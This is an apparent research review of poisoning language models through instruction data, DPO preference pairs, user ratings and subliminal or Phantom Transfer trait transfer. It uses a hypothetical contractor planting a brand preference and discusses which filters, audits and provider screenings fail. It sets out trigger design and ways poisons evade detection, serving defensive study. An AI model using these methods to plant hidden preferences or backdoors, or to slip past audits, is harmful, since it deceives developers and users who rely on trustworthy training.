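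This was hard to foresee from tests on the attacker's own kind of data, because the same LLaMA model had produced the payload on only 13.0% of ordinary Alpaca requests. A low rate of accidental activation in testing is therefore weak evidence of a low rate in use, unless the test requests resemble those of the model's eventual users.

Word-based and fluency filters do badly against these triggers, but a style disguises only the request, not the payload in the answer. BAIT, a scanner that searches a trained model for the payload instead of the trigger, recovered it from 220 of 240 models poisoned with the six styles. When the researchers began every training answer with the same harmless sentence as a decoy, BAIT recovered the payload from only 64. An attacker who contributes only a few examples could not use this decoy, because it has to be added to the whole dataset.

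### From classifiers to instruction data

Both kinds of model can learn a style as a trigger, and both learn a distinctive register more easily than a plain paraphrase. The very high success rates of attacks on classifiers don't carry over as well to the other kind. AttrBkd often passed 90% success when 1% of the data was poisoned, while BadStyle with ordinary training mostly stayed below 90% when 20% was poisoned. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, datasets and payloads, but it gives no reason to expect that 50 poisoned examples in 10,000 would be enough.

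Neither study tested a single narrow attribute as the trigger for free-text answers. BadStyle's informal and step-by-step styles come closest, and they were among its less reliable styles. Xu and colleagues made LLaMA2-7B produce fixed sentences more than 90% of the time, but those sentences were unrelated to the input, and the paper leaves open-ended generation to future work.

The payloads were also easy to find. In BadStyle, about a fifth of the training answers ended with the same web address, which a simple count of repeated phrases would reveal. A contractor who paired clipped requests with good advice and an occasional mention of Fernley would be much harder to detect. But the model would also have a weaker signal to learn from, and these experiments don't show whether it would learn the rule.

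## Poisoned preference pairs in which both answers look acceptable

The contractor can also hide a payload in preference data. Suppose the gardening company collects preference pairs, and he supplies fifty about tomatoes. Both answers in each pair give sound advice, but only the preferred one recommends a Fernley can. A reviewer would accept either answer alone and might well accept the ranking too. But the model learns from the difference between the answers, and that difference is the same in all fifty pairs.

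### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the training method usually called DPO. Its loss for one pair is

loss = −log *σ*(*β* · *m*)

*m* = log [*π*(*y*₊ | *x*) / *π*₀(*y*₊ | *x*)] − log [*π*(*y*₋ | *x*) / *π*₀(*y*₋ | *x*)]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₊ the preferred answer and *y*₋ the rejected one. *π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training assigns to a whole answer *y*, and *π*₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the same model taken before preference training. The first logarithm measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. Their difference, *m*, is the log-ratio margin.

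The function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) converts the scaled margin into an estimated probability that an annotator would choose *y*₊. The constant *β* controls how far the model may drift from the reference. A smaller *β* requires a larger margin for the same reduction in loss.

Before training, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0, *σ*(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If *β* is 0.1 and the margin grows to 5, *σ*(0.5) is 0.622 and the loss falls to 0.474. The ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's is then about 148 times what it was at the start.

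The model can reach that margin in several ways:

| Change in log probability, preferred answer | Change in log probability, rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 0 | 5 | 0.474 |
| +1 | −4 | 5 | 0.474 |
| −2 | −7 | 5 | 0.474 |

In the last row, the preferred answer is about one-seventh as probable as before training, but the loss is the same because the rejected answer's probability fell further.

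The subtraction also cancels text that the two answers share. A text's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, so if both tomato answers open with the same advice about soil, that advice adds the same amount to each side. Any shared text after the answers diverge cancels only approximately. A closely matched pair therefore puts much more of the training signal on a short payload than ordinary fine-tuning does.

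Differences that vary from pair to pair, such as length in one and tone in another, push the model in different directions and partly offset each other. The Fernley difference pushes it in the same direction fifty times, so the effect accumulates. Bias can build up this way without an attacker, which may be how the OLMo 3 model became more sycophantic during preference training.

### Plausible pairs and flipped labels

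A preference pair is clean-label if a competent reader would accept its ranking. The contractor's pairs probably qualify, especially if he makes the rejected answers slightly worse. Many published attacks instead flip the label, marking the worse answer as preferred.

A second annotator can catch a flipped label if one answer is clearly better. If 95% of honest annotators would choose the same answer, a second annotator would dispute a flipped label 95% of the time and an honest one only 5% of the time. But if the answers are so close that annotators split 55 to 45, those rates become 55% and 45%. If 50 of 10,000 such pairs were flipped, discarding every disputed pair would remove about 27 poisoned pairs and nearly 4,500 clean ones.

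Re-ranking does nothing about the contractor's plausible pairs, because the second annotator would agree with him.

### Putting a name in the preferred answer

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of the Fernley attack in *PoisonBench*. They had GPT-4o-mini lightly revise the preferred answer in 3% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, so that it mentioned a chosen name or subject. They left the rejected answers unchanged and used a short everyday phrase in the prompt as the trigger.

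The researchers trained 22 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. For six of them, the table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned model mentioned the name when the trigger was present than a clean model did.

| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 47.0 | 22.5 | 0.8 | 18.4 |
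| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.8 | 1.7 | 77.7 | 40.9 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.6 | 86.1 | 14.3 | 64.1 | 42.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 66.5 | 76.8 | 54.4 | 18.5 | 54.0 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 64.8 | 82.9 | 97.5 | 82.3 | 81.9 |

These six include the most and least vulnerable of the 22. Model size doesn't explain the differences in vulnerability, and a model's result for one name is a poor guide to its result for another. A developer who tested Llama-3-8B only with "Tesla" would have badly underestimated the risk from "Trump".

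Without the trigger, the average change was under 3 points for every model except Llama-2-13B, where it was about 7. But the attack made some triggered answers worse. A clean Qwen-1.5-14B beat the dataset's original preferred answers on helpfulness 58% of the time, while the poisoned versions did so only 26% to 51% of the time. Even if the planted answers read naturally, the trained model didn't always work the name in as smoothly.

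The everyday trigger also made the attack much less effective. On Llama-3-8B, three words or phrases out of place in the conversation raised the "Tesla" result from 5.6 points to between 85 and 97. Conspicuous writing styles had a similar advantage over plain paraphrases.

Fu and colleagues varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve to the results. For "Tesla" on Llama-3-8B, with *f* as the share of answers that mention the name and *r* as the poison rate, it is

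log *f* = 143.37*r* − 7.41

With natural logarithms, this curve predicts a mention in about 0.1% of answers at the contractor's 0.5% poison rate, 0.25% at 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Nearly all of the effect comes at the top of the range, which casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model. But the fit is only a rough guide. The corresponding curve for Qwen-1.5-14B predicts about 6% at a 3% poison rate, where the main experiment measured a rise of 65 points.

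### Flipping close calls

PoisonBench also tested flipped labels in 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each answer separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. The researchers picked one of these qualities and swapped the labels on pairs where the preferred answer scored higher on it. They gave priority to pairs whose answers were similar in overall quality, reasoning that these flips would be harder to notice. An annotator who judged only overall quality might miss many of them, but would be more likely to catch them by scoring the targeted quality.

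An automatic scoring model then graded the trained models' answers. When the trigger was present, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points and instruction-following by 15 to 48. Truthfulness fell by at most about 20 points and honesty by at most 12.

In a related test, the trigger was a year stated in the prompt. Llama-3-8B scored about 63 for helpfulness when the year was from 2020 to 2023, and 27 when it was 2024 or 2025, the years used in the poisoned pairs. It also scored low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), although neither year had appeared in the training prompts. A poisoner can therefore make the trigger cover later years without writing an example for each one.

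Changing the training method helped little. On Llama-2-7B, flipped labels lowered scores by an average of 30.0 points with DPO and 28.6 with rDPO, a variant designed for noisy labels. rDPO may have helped so little because it was designed for random errors, while the attacker's errors all push the model in the same direction. IPO did best, with an average drop of 22.7 points, but its helpfulness score also shifted by 21 points when the trigger was absent, compared with 12 for DPO. Some of its apparent resistance may therefore mean that the damage was less confined to triggered prompts.

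### Natural triggers with unnatural rankings

Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, used anger as the trigger. They generated thousands of varied angry sentences, chose a representative subset and attached them to violent requests in the preference data. They flipped the labels to favor harmful answers. They wanted the model to help with violent requests whenever the user sounded angry, even if it had never seen the same angry wording.

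The next table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to violent requests with angry sentences absent from training.

| How the attacker chose the triggers | 1% of pairs poisoned | 10% of pairs poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed, rare word | 47.8% | 51.2% |
| Many random angry sentences | 62.4% | 63.4% |
| Many representative angry sentences | 71.7% | 85.6% |

In the first row, the baseline, a model trained on an unrelated rare word already gave harmful answers to about half of these requests. Training on representative angry sentences raised that share by roughly 24 percentage points at the lower poison rate and 34 at the higher one.

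This is good evidence that preference training can teach a model to treat an emotional tone as a trigger, but the poisoned pairs are not plausible. Each ranks a harmful answer to a violent request above a safer one. A second annotator following the developer's safety guidelines should reverse that ranking, however natural the angry sentence sounds.

### Learning a preference without acting on it

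A small preference experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) came closer to pairs in which both answers look acceptable. The paper mostly studied poisoned datasets that improve a model's benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use them. In the preference experiment, the trigger was the topic of artificial intelligence. The preferred answer in each poisoned pair expressed a negative view of AI, and the rejected answer gave similar information without that view. Neither answer was harmful, though a reader might object to the unrequested opinion.

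The researchers poisoned 10% of the pairs and ran DPO once on each of two models. They measured how often each model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, and how often its answers to new prompts about AI contained the negative view.

| Model | Favors the planted answer in training pairs, before | After | Negative answers to new prompts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
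| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 99.6% | 1% | 7% |

Both models learned the planted ranking almost perfectly but seldom acted on it. Wu and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that this is because DPO trains a relative preference and doesn't directly make the planted answer likely. An invented example shows how that could happen:

| Possible answer to a question about AI | Before training | After training |
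|---|---|---|
| The planted negative answer | 1% | 2% |
| The matching neutral answer | 6% | 0.1% |
| Every other answer | 93% | 97.9% |

The model now ranks the negative answer well above the neutral answer in the pair, by a margin of about 4.8, nearly the same as in the earlier worked example. But it still generates the negative answer only 2% of the time. Most of the probability that the neutral answer lost has gone to other answers, many of which may also be neutral.

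Another possible explanation is that the models memorized which answer to favor in each training pair. The experiment can't rule this out, because it measured the ranking only on those pairs and the behavior on new prompts. Ranking unseen pairs would show whether the preference itself had carried over.

The gap isn't inevitable with DPO, since Qwen-1.5-14B produced PoisonBench's planted names very often at a lower poison rate. A fixed phrase and a single name are probably easier to connect than a broad topic and an attitude. Wu and colleagues' attacks through ordinary fine-tuning succeeded at least 82% of the time, but with different payloads and mostly different models. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only two preference runs. Still, the gap means that a developer can't judge the danger of poisoned pairs from how well the model has learned their rankings.

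### Votes from ordinary users

Some developers also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to a chatbot's answers. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is one of those users, who can write prompts and rate answers but can't write the answers. The attacker has to get the model to produce a false statement some of the time, then upvote the answers that contain it. If the model already produced the statement every time, the upvotes would have little effect on it.

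Most of the experiments used KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from individual ratings rather than pairs. The researchers first placed false answers directly in the training data to find out how much preference training could teach a model. After training on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, a 7-billion-parameter model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice tests and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a short general-knowledge test barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%.

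These figures are an upper bound for an attacker with access to the data, not the success rate of a user who can only vote. The paper reports that voting alone also planted invented facts, false financial news and insecure coding habits after hundreds of interactions, and that the attack worked with DPO as well.

A poison rate of 10% would be very high for one user of a popular chatbot. A few hundred votes among millions might still matter, depending largely on whether the number of poisoned votes counts for more than their share, and the evidence on that is mixed. The votes may also be easier to spot than the word "ordinary" implies. A reviewer can't look up a fact about an imaginary animal, but a prompt written to get a false answer would probably look odd to anyone who read it.

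### Correct text with altered images

The strictest clean-label result for preference data involves models that handle both images and text. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) leaves every prompt, answer and ranking correct and makes imperceptible changes to the images. It reports success rates of up to 98% with 2% of the data poisoned. The attacker needs the starting model's weights to calculate the changes. The result doesn't directly apply to text-only data, because text has no real equivalent of an invisible pixel change.

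Jian and Yang also say that people can detect earlier preference attacks, including those that flip labels, by inspection. That seems right for GREAT's pairs but too strong for the PoisonBench pairs whose answers are close in quality.

### Comparing pairs across the dataset

An auditor that reads one pair at a time may find nothing wrong. In May 2026, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues reported in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* that four of five frontier LLM auditors never flagged a harmless-looking preference set, and the fifth flagged it about 8% of the time.

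Preference data gives a developer one advantage over instruction data, because the rejected answers serve as a comparison group. The gardening company could count how often each word appears only in the preferred answer and how often only in the rejected one. For "Fernley", the counts would be 50 and 0. If the name were equally likely to appear in either answer, the chance of all 50 mentions falling in the preferred answers would be 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

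Honest pairs also have consistent differences, since annotators may favor longer or more polite answers. The company would therefore need to compare the tomato pairs with pairs about other plants, or the contractor's pairs with those from other suppliers. A word count would miss an attitude expressed in different words each time. To detect one, the company could subtract the numbers that represent the rejected answer's meaning from those for the preferred answer, and look for a direction that many of these differences share.

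Few published studies have tested dataset-wide checks for poisoned preference pairs. Dutta and colleagues tested two on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 10% of its pairs poisoned. Spectral signatures, which flags examples that stand out along a main direction of variation in the model's internal representations, reduced attack success on unseen angry sentences from 75.8% to 72.5%. Activation clustering, which flags suspicious groups in those representations, reduced it to 75.2%.

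Both methods search for unusual examples rather than a consistent difference between preferred and rejected answers, so their failure is little evidence against the paired counts described above. None of the six existing defenses in that comparison involved ranking the pairs again, which is the obvious remedy for flipped labels. Wu and colleagues tested two filters, but only on their fine-tuning examples, not on their preference pairs. Counting paired differences takes little compute and should expose a repeated brand name, but none of these studies measured its detection rate or false positive rate on plausible pairs.

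## Traits carried by ordinary-looking text

Nearly all the poisons described so far have a payload that is visible in the text. The contractor's answers name Fernley, so a developer who counted brand names could find them. But a model can also learn a preference from text that never mentions the preferred thing. Suppose the contractor has a model that favors Fernley answer gardening questions, then deletes every answer that names a brand. The remaining answers might still pass on some of the preference, and they would contain no words for a reviewer to flag.

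### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the numbers. The student picked owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, according to Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Teachers with broadly harmful tendencies also passed them on through numbers.

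Gisler and colleagues replaced the numbers with ordinary English. They had two versions of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes. Only one version was instructed to love a certain animal. Another model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. The researchers then trained fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases from one version or the other.

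They also ran a harsher test, in which the teacher model with a favorite animal had to paraphrase insults to that animal. The table shows how many percentage points more often its student named the animal than a student of the neutral teacher did.

| Animal | Paraphrases of unrelated sentences | Paraphrases of insults to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
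| Owl | +3.6 (could be chance) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

Only two of the five preferences transferred strongly, but those two did so even when every sentence contradicted them. A different model rechecked samples of the dolphin and eagle paraphrases and rejected only about 2%, so changes of meaning probably don't explain the result, although the study lacked human validation. Because a faithful paraphrase is a correct response to a request for one, these examples are clean-label even under the strict definition, which few of the attacks on free text meet.

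Skills can pass this way as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters and had it answer ordinary Alpaca requests. A fresh copy of the original model got better at counting letters after training on those answers, while a copy trained on the original model's answers stayed at its original 26.6% accuracy.

### Why the original effect is fragile

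In these experiments the teacher and student started as the same model, and the usual explanation depends on this. An instruction to love owls slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same starting weights can reproduce those changes most easily by becoming more like the teacher, including in its love of owls. A student with different starting weights would reproduce them in some other way.

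The original study found that transfer through numbers largely required a shared base model. Later work has found weak transfer without one. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen and a Llama model on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports statistically significant transfer between small models with different starting weights, including models from two families.

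The effect also depends on training settings. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it was strongest at middling LoRA ranks, which set the size of the added weights, and vanished when they trained the whole model. A Qwen student of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when it had none, compared with 8.9% before training. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found no effect from full training in three model families. Someone who only contributes data can't control these settings, so number sequences would be an unreliable poison.

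### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues adapted the idea to ordinary instruction data, and their version, Phantom Transfer, works across model families much more easily. A teacher, either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, answered the Alpaca requests under a hidden instruction to love Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers also told it to answer as briefly as possible, which limited how much of the sentiment could show in the text.

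They then removed references to the target in two passes. The first used about 100 search patterns per target, covering indirect references as well as names. In the second, a language model rated each remaining example three times, and they discarded any example in which it found any sign of the sentiment.

The researchers tested the trained students by asking them 50 versions of a question about their favorite religion, president, leader or country. The table shows how often each student named the target after training on Gemma-3's answers.

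| Target | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma-3-12B | OLMo-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 80% | 66% | 62% | 42% |
| Reagan | 84% | 76% | 92% | 74% |
| Stalin | 16% | 65% | 18% | 2% |
| United Kingdom | 44% | 46% | 34% | 10% |

When the teacher had no hidden instruction, students trained on its equally short answers named the target at most 2% of the time. The attack also worked on newer models, but its success varied widely by model and target. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%, while Gemma-4-12B named Reagan 6% and Catholicism 38%.

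Poisoned data can change a model's claims about itself as well as its preferences. After training on 5,000 poisoned answers, Llama-3.1-8B claimed to be conscious in 56% of tests, compared with 16% after clean training.

The attack works much better for some targets than for others. Draganov and colleagues repeated it with 30 public figures on three sizes of Gemma-3. Marie Curie and Nelson Mandela gained at least 38 percentage points on every size, but Pablo Picasso and George Orwell gained nothing on any. Only 6 of the 30 gained 10 points or more on each of the two smaller models, and 11 did on the largest. The smaller models tended to shift toward people they already favored. Fernley would presumably be a harder target still, since it is an invented brand and a model has no existing preference for it that the attack could strengthen.

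### The share of poison and the kind of request

Every example in the main datasets was poisoned, and all of these datasets trained the model to give short answers. They therefore provide little evidence about a contributor who supplies only a small part of the data, or about assistants whose customers expect longer replies.

When the researchers did mix in clean answers, the attack's strength depended on the poisons' share of the data, not their number. A commenter on *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, the same team's blog post about an earlier version of the study, gave a plausible explanation. Clean examples don't contain a backdoor's rare trigger, so they don't weaken the backdoor, but a general fondness for Catholicism has no trigger, so every clean answer pulls the model back toward neutrality. By that reasoning, 50 poisons in 10,000 would almost certainly be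 too few.

The effect also depended on how open-ended the requests were. In tests with Gemma-3 as the student, 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended requests, such as writing a story, made it name Catholicism more than half the time. The same number of answers to moderately open requests left the rate below 20%. A teacher can tell a story in many ways, and each choice can reflect the sentiment, whereas a sum has one answer. Still, supplementing the open-ended set with poisoned answers to narrow questions produced a significantly stronger effect than supplementing it with clean ones. The poisoned answers may carry a little of the sentiment themselves, or they may just not counteract it the way clean answers do.

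The most realistic source of such a dataset is therefore someone who supplies all of it, or a model that writes all of its responses. If a developer uses a model to regenerate responses, as the Olmo developers did for their chat prompts, a hidden preference in that model could spread through the whole set. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it, which may reveal a trait that the text does not.

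### Attack success after each filter

The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after each defense. The stronger of the two word-frequency filters used the same teacher's clean answers as its reference dataset, so that poisoning was the main difference between the reference and the training data. The representation-based filters (Isolation Forest, SPECTRE, spectral signatures and activation clustering) look for examples with an unusual meaning.

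| Defense | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% of the data | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, ordinary reference | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, clean answers as reference | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Paraphrase of every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Isolation Forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
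| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Classifier trained on known poisons | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Small differences in this table mean very little, because the results vary a lot by chance and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat each run. For example, on OLMo-2 the rate for Stalin was 2% with no defense and 35% after a random tenth of the data was removed. Removing data at random is very unlikely to have helped the attack that much.

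Paraphrasing weakened the attack. GPT-5.1-mini reworded every answer, changing "Bin liners" to "Trash bags" in one list of party supplies. Averaged over the four students and four targets, the attack succeeded 35.9% of the time after paraphrasing, compared with 55.7% after random removal. That is a drop of more than a third, though the paper calls the reductions marginal. The attack still succeeded far more often than the clean rate of about 0.25%, so the poison can't lie only in the exact choice of words.

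The failure of the representation-based filters is less informative than it looks, because these methods search for a minority of examples that differ from the rest, and a fully poisoned dataset has no clean majority. This limitation doesn't explain the failure of the second word-frequency filter, which had clean answers to compare with. It also doesn't explain why the language-model judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, even though it was told exactly how the attack worked.

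The classifier in the last row shows that single examples do contain some signal. It classified each answer as clean or poisoned toward one of the four targets, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The paper gives its accuracy as roughly 30% in one place and 40% in another. That is too low to filter a dataset accurately, but it might be enough to judge a dataset as a whole. If a classifier flagged 10% of clean examples and 15% of poisoned ones, then in a sample of 1,000 it would flag about 100 if all were clean and 150 if all were poisoned. Chance alone would usually move either count by only about 10, so the developer would know that something was wrong, but not which examples to remove. However, training such a classifier requires labeled poisons for the right target, which a real developer would rarely have.

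A simpler remedy is to have a trustworthy model write new answers to the requests, since the main attack does not change the requests. Paraphrasing the existing answers is less effective because it preserves what they say.

### What might carry the sentiment

For subliminal learning, Blank and colleagues offer a fairly specific mechanism. As a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Let *h*(*s*, *x*) be the activations when the model reads request *x* under instruction *s*. The average effect of an instruction to love cats is then

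*v* = average over *x* of [*h*(love cats, *x*) − *h*(neutral, *x*)]

This *v* is a single direction in the space of possible activations. Adding it to the activations of a model with no such instruction makes the model behave much as if it had one. Researchers call a direction used this way a steering vector. On this account, the student learns to add a similar vector to its own activations because doing so helps it predict the teacher's numbers.

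Several experiments support the idea. When the researchers removed *v* from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait. Undoing the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of the trait. The mechanism also helps predict which traits will transfer. For four of 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the vector never made Qwen name the animal, and subliminal learning failed for the same four.

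The vector may also explain why traits fail to pass between model families, since the traces it leaves in a list of numbers are specific to one model. When the researchers steered OLMo with its own vector for a trait, it became worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen teacher with that trait. They do not claim that the vector alone explains everything, because removing it from a student left part of the preference in place.

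Shared starting weights can't fully explain Phantom Transfer, because it works between model families, but they may strengthen it. When GPT-4.1 was the teacher, a GPT-4.1 student named Catholicism, Reagan and the United Kingdom 90% to 96% of the time, while the other three students did so 10% to 68% of the time. Gemma-3 showed no such advantage when trained on its own answers.

Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn many of the same associations from human writing. For example, a warm view of Britain is associated with certain subjects and phrases, and any model trained on enough text will have learned this association. Some answers that passed the first filters fit this explanation well. When asked for two examples of a liquid, the pro-UK teacher model answered "Tea. Rain." Shared associations would also explain why open-ended requests work better and why the attack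 survives paraphrasing.

Removing the answers that a judge could connect to the target didn't stop the attack, so any remaining associations must be subtler than ones like tea and rain. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that its researchers can't identify the poison in the data even when they know the target.

They also tried to reproduce the attack with a steering vector and failed. They computed the vector from Gemma-3-4B's activations on 500 requests and used it to steer the model through 10,000 answers, which they did not filter. Many of the answers were openly devout. One appealed to "the grace of God" in explaining how to flip the word "Hello" upside down. Students still named the target or something closely related at most 26% of the time, and usually less than 20%.

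This puzzling result doesn't refute the single-direction account of subliminal learning. In the main version of the test, the students were different models from the teacher, and Blank and colleagues expect transfer to be weak in that case. Draganov and colleagues also acknowledge that constructing the vector another way might work better. Common associations currently look like the best explanation for Phantom Transfer, mostly because the alternatives fit it poorly.

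### Auditing the trained models

A developer who can't find the poison in the data may still be able to detect it by auditing the trained model. Draganov and colleagues ran three audits on student models with a preference for Reagan. One used Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions another, and it scored the students much like an unpoisoned model. Another supplied the start of the model's answer, such as an opening about its loyalties, and gave mixed results.

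The most effective method was to ask each model directly about its favorite thing, its loyalties and what it should or shouldn't mention, then have GPT-5 judge the replies. GPT-5 flagged a problem in every evaluation of the poisoned models and in 30% of evaluations of the control, but it identified the problem much less often. Its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of evaluations for GPT-4.1, 30% for Gemma-3 and none for the other two models. The only control was a Gemma-3 model, so for the other poisoned models the comparison mixes the effects of poisoning with ordinary differences between models.

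When asked about presidents, the poisoned GPT-4.1 named Reagan 84% of the time and a cleanly trained one never did, so an auditor who happened to ask would have seen the problem at once. Asking for favorites in a few hundred categories and comparing the answers with a clean model's would take little effort. The auditor might not need the exact category, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students also come to prefer things similar to the teacher's favorite. In Phantom Transfer, OLMo-2 named Catholicism 42% of the time, but 92% of its answers mentioned some form of Christianity.

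A trigger makes the audit much harder. The researchers built a second dataset, half of it clean, that made models favor Catholicism mainly when a request mentioned Reagan. Direct questions now raised suspicion in 80% of evaluations for Gemma-3, but only 20% for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 mini and none for OLMo-2, compared with 10% for the control. No explanation mentioned Reagan or Catholicism for any model. The attack was also less reliable with a trigger, since the reverse pairing, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the favorite, worked much less well.

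An ordinary benchmark might have shown that something was wrong in some cases. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, GPT-4.1 mini scored 56% after training on Gemma-3's clean answers and 23% to 36% after training on its poisoned ones. With GPT-4.1 as the teacher, the gap was smaller (70% versus 56% to 63%). A low score doesn't reveal the target, and a developer without a clean version for comparison might blame the short answers.

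Inspecting the weights could avoid the need to guess the right question. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called weight lens that identified nearly every student model's trait from the weights of that one model. The students learned from number sequences, where a single direction seems to account for most of the effect, so the method may work less well on Phantom Transfer.

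## Screening data uploaded to fine-tuning services

Testing a trained model is hard when the tester doesn't know what to ask. A company that sells fine-tuning has an advantage over most testers because it holds the customer's dataset, the original model and the tuned model. It can read the dataset to decide what to ask both models.

In other respects the provider's task is harder than the gardening company's. The company only had to find a contractor's 50 examples among 9,950 good ones and drop them. The provider's customer supplies every example, so there may be no clean majority to compare with. The customer also already knows any trigger and can use it in the prompts they later write. The provider therefore has to decide whether to release the model at all.

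Providers also look for a different payload. They worry about misuse, such as a customer who trains away a model's refusals so that it will help with crimes. If Fernley's manufacturer uploads 10,000 answers that praise its watering cans, the provider has little reason to object, because the manufacturer is paying for the behavior it wants.

### What providers say they check

According to the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence and advice on illegal acts. If too many of the evaluated examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories were responsible. This helps honest customers fix their data, but presumably also helps dishonest ones adjust theirs to pass the test.

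In 2025 documentation quoted by Davies and colleagues, OpenAI also described a check that rejects uploaded datasets with too many examples that violate its policies. The 2026 guide doesn't mention this check. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers complain about "unsafe training file" errors with GPT-4.1 models and ask what causes them.

OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, on May 7, 2026 it shut out organizations that had never used fine-tuning, and from January 6, 2027 the remaining customers can no longer start new jobs. Models already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so any harmful model that passed the checks could outlast the service.

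A 2025 version of Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers only GPT-4-era models, describes two checks. Before training, Microsoft scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if anything exceeds a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the tuned model and withholds the model if harmful answers are too frequent. Customers can't change the thresholds.

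Amazon's documentation describes checks on models while they are in use. In April 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, said it may run automatic classifiers on the inputs and outputs of customized models, without human review. The August version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* for AWS's European cloud lets the company store or review some inputs and outputs in limited circumstances.

Content scans are worth having because openly harmful data can be effective even in small amounts. In January 2024, Stanford HAI, a research institute, described how ten such examples, at a cost of 20 cents, overrode many of a model's safeguards. But scans also block legitimate work. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, reported that Microsoft's check had rejected her organization's training job for violence, apparently because of 70 examples the organization needed to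 build a classifier.

### Pointwise undetectability

A pointwise filter gives each example *x* a verdict *f*(*x*), which is 1 if the example is unacceptable and 0 otherwise. A provider might reject a dataset when the total exceeds some limit *t*:

Σ *f*(*xᵢ*) > *t*

Adding up the verdicts doesn't make this a comparison between examples, because each *f*(*xᵢ*) still depends on one example alone.

Davies and colleagues call an attack pointwise undetectable if every training example, and every later exchange with the tuned model, follows the provider's policies and has a response that the original model could plausibly have written.

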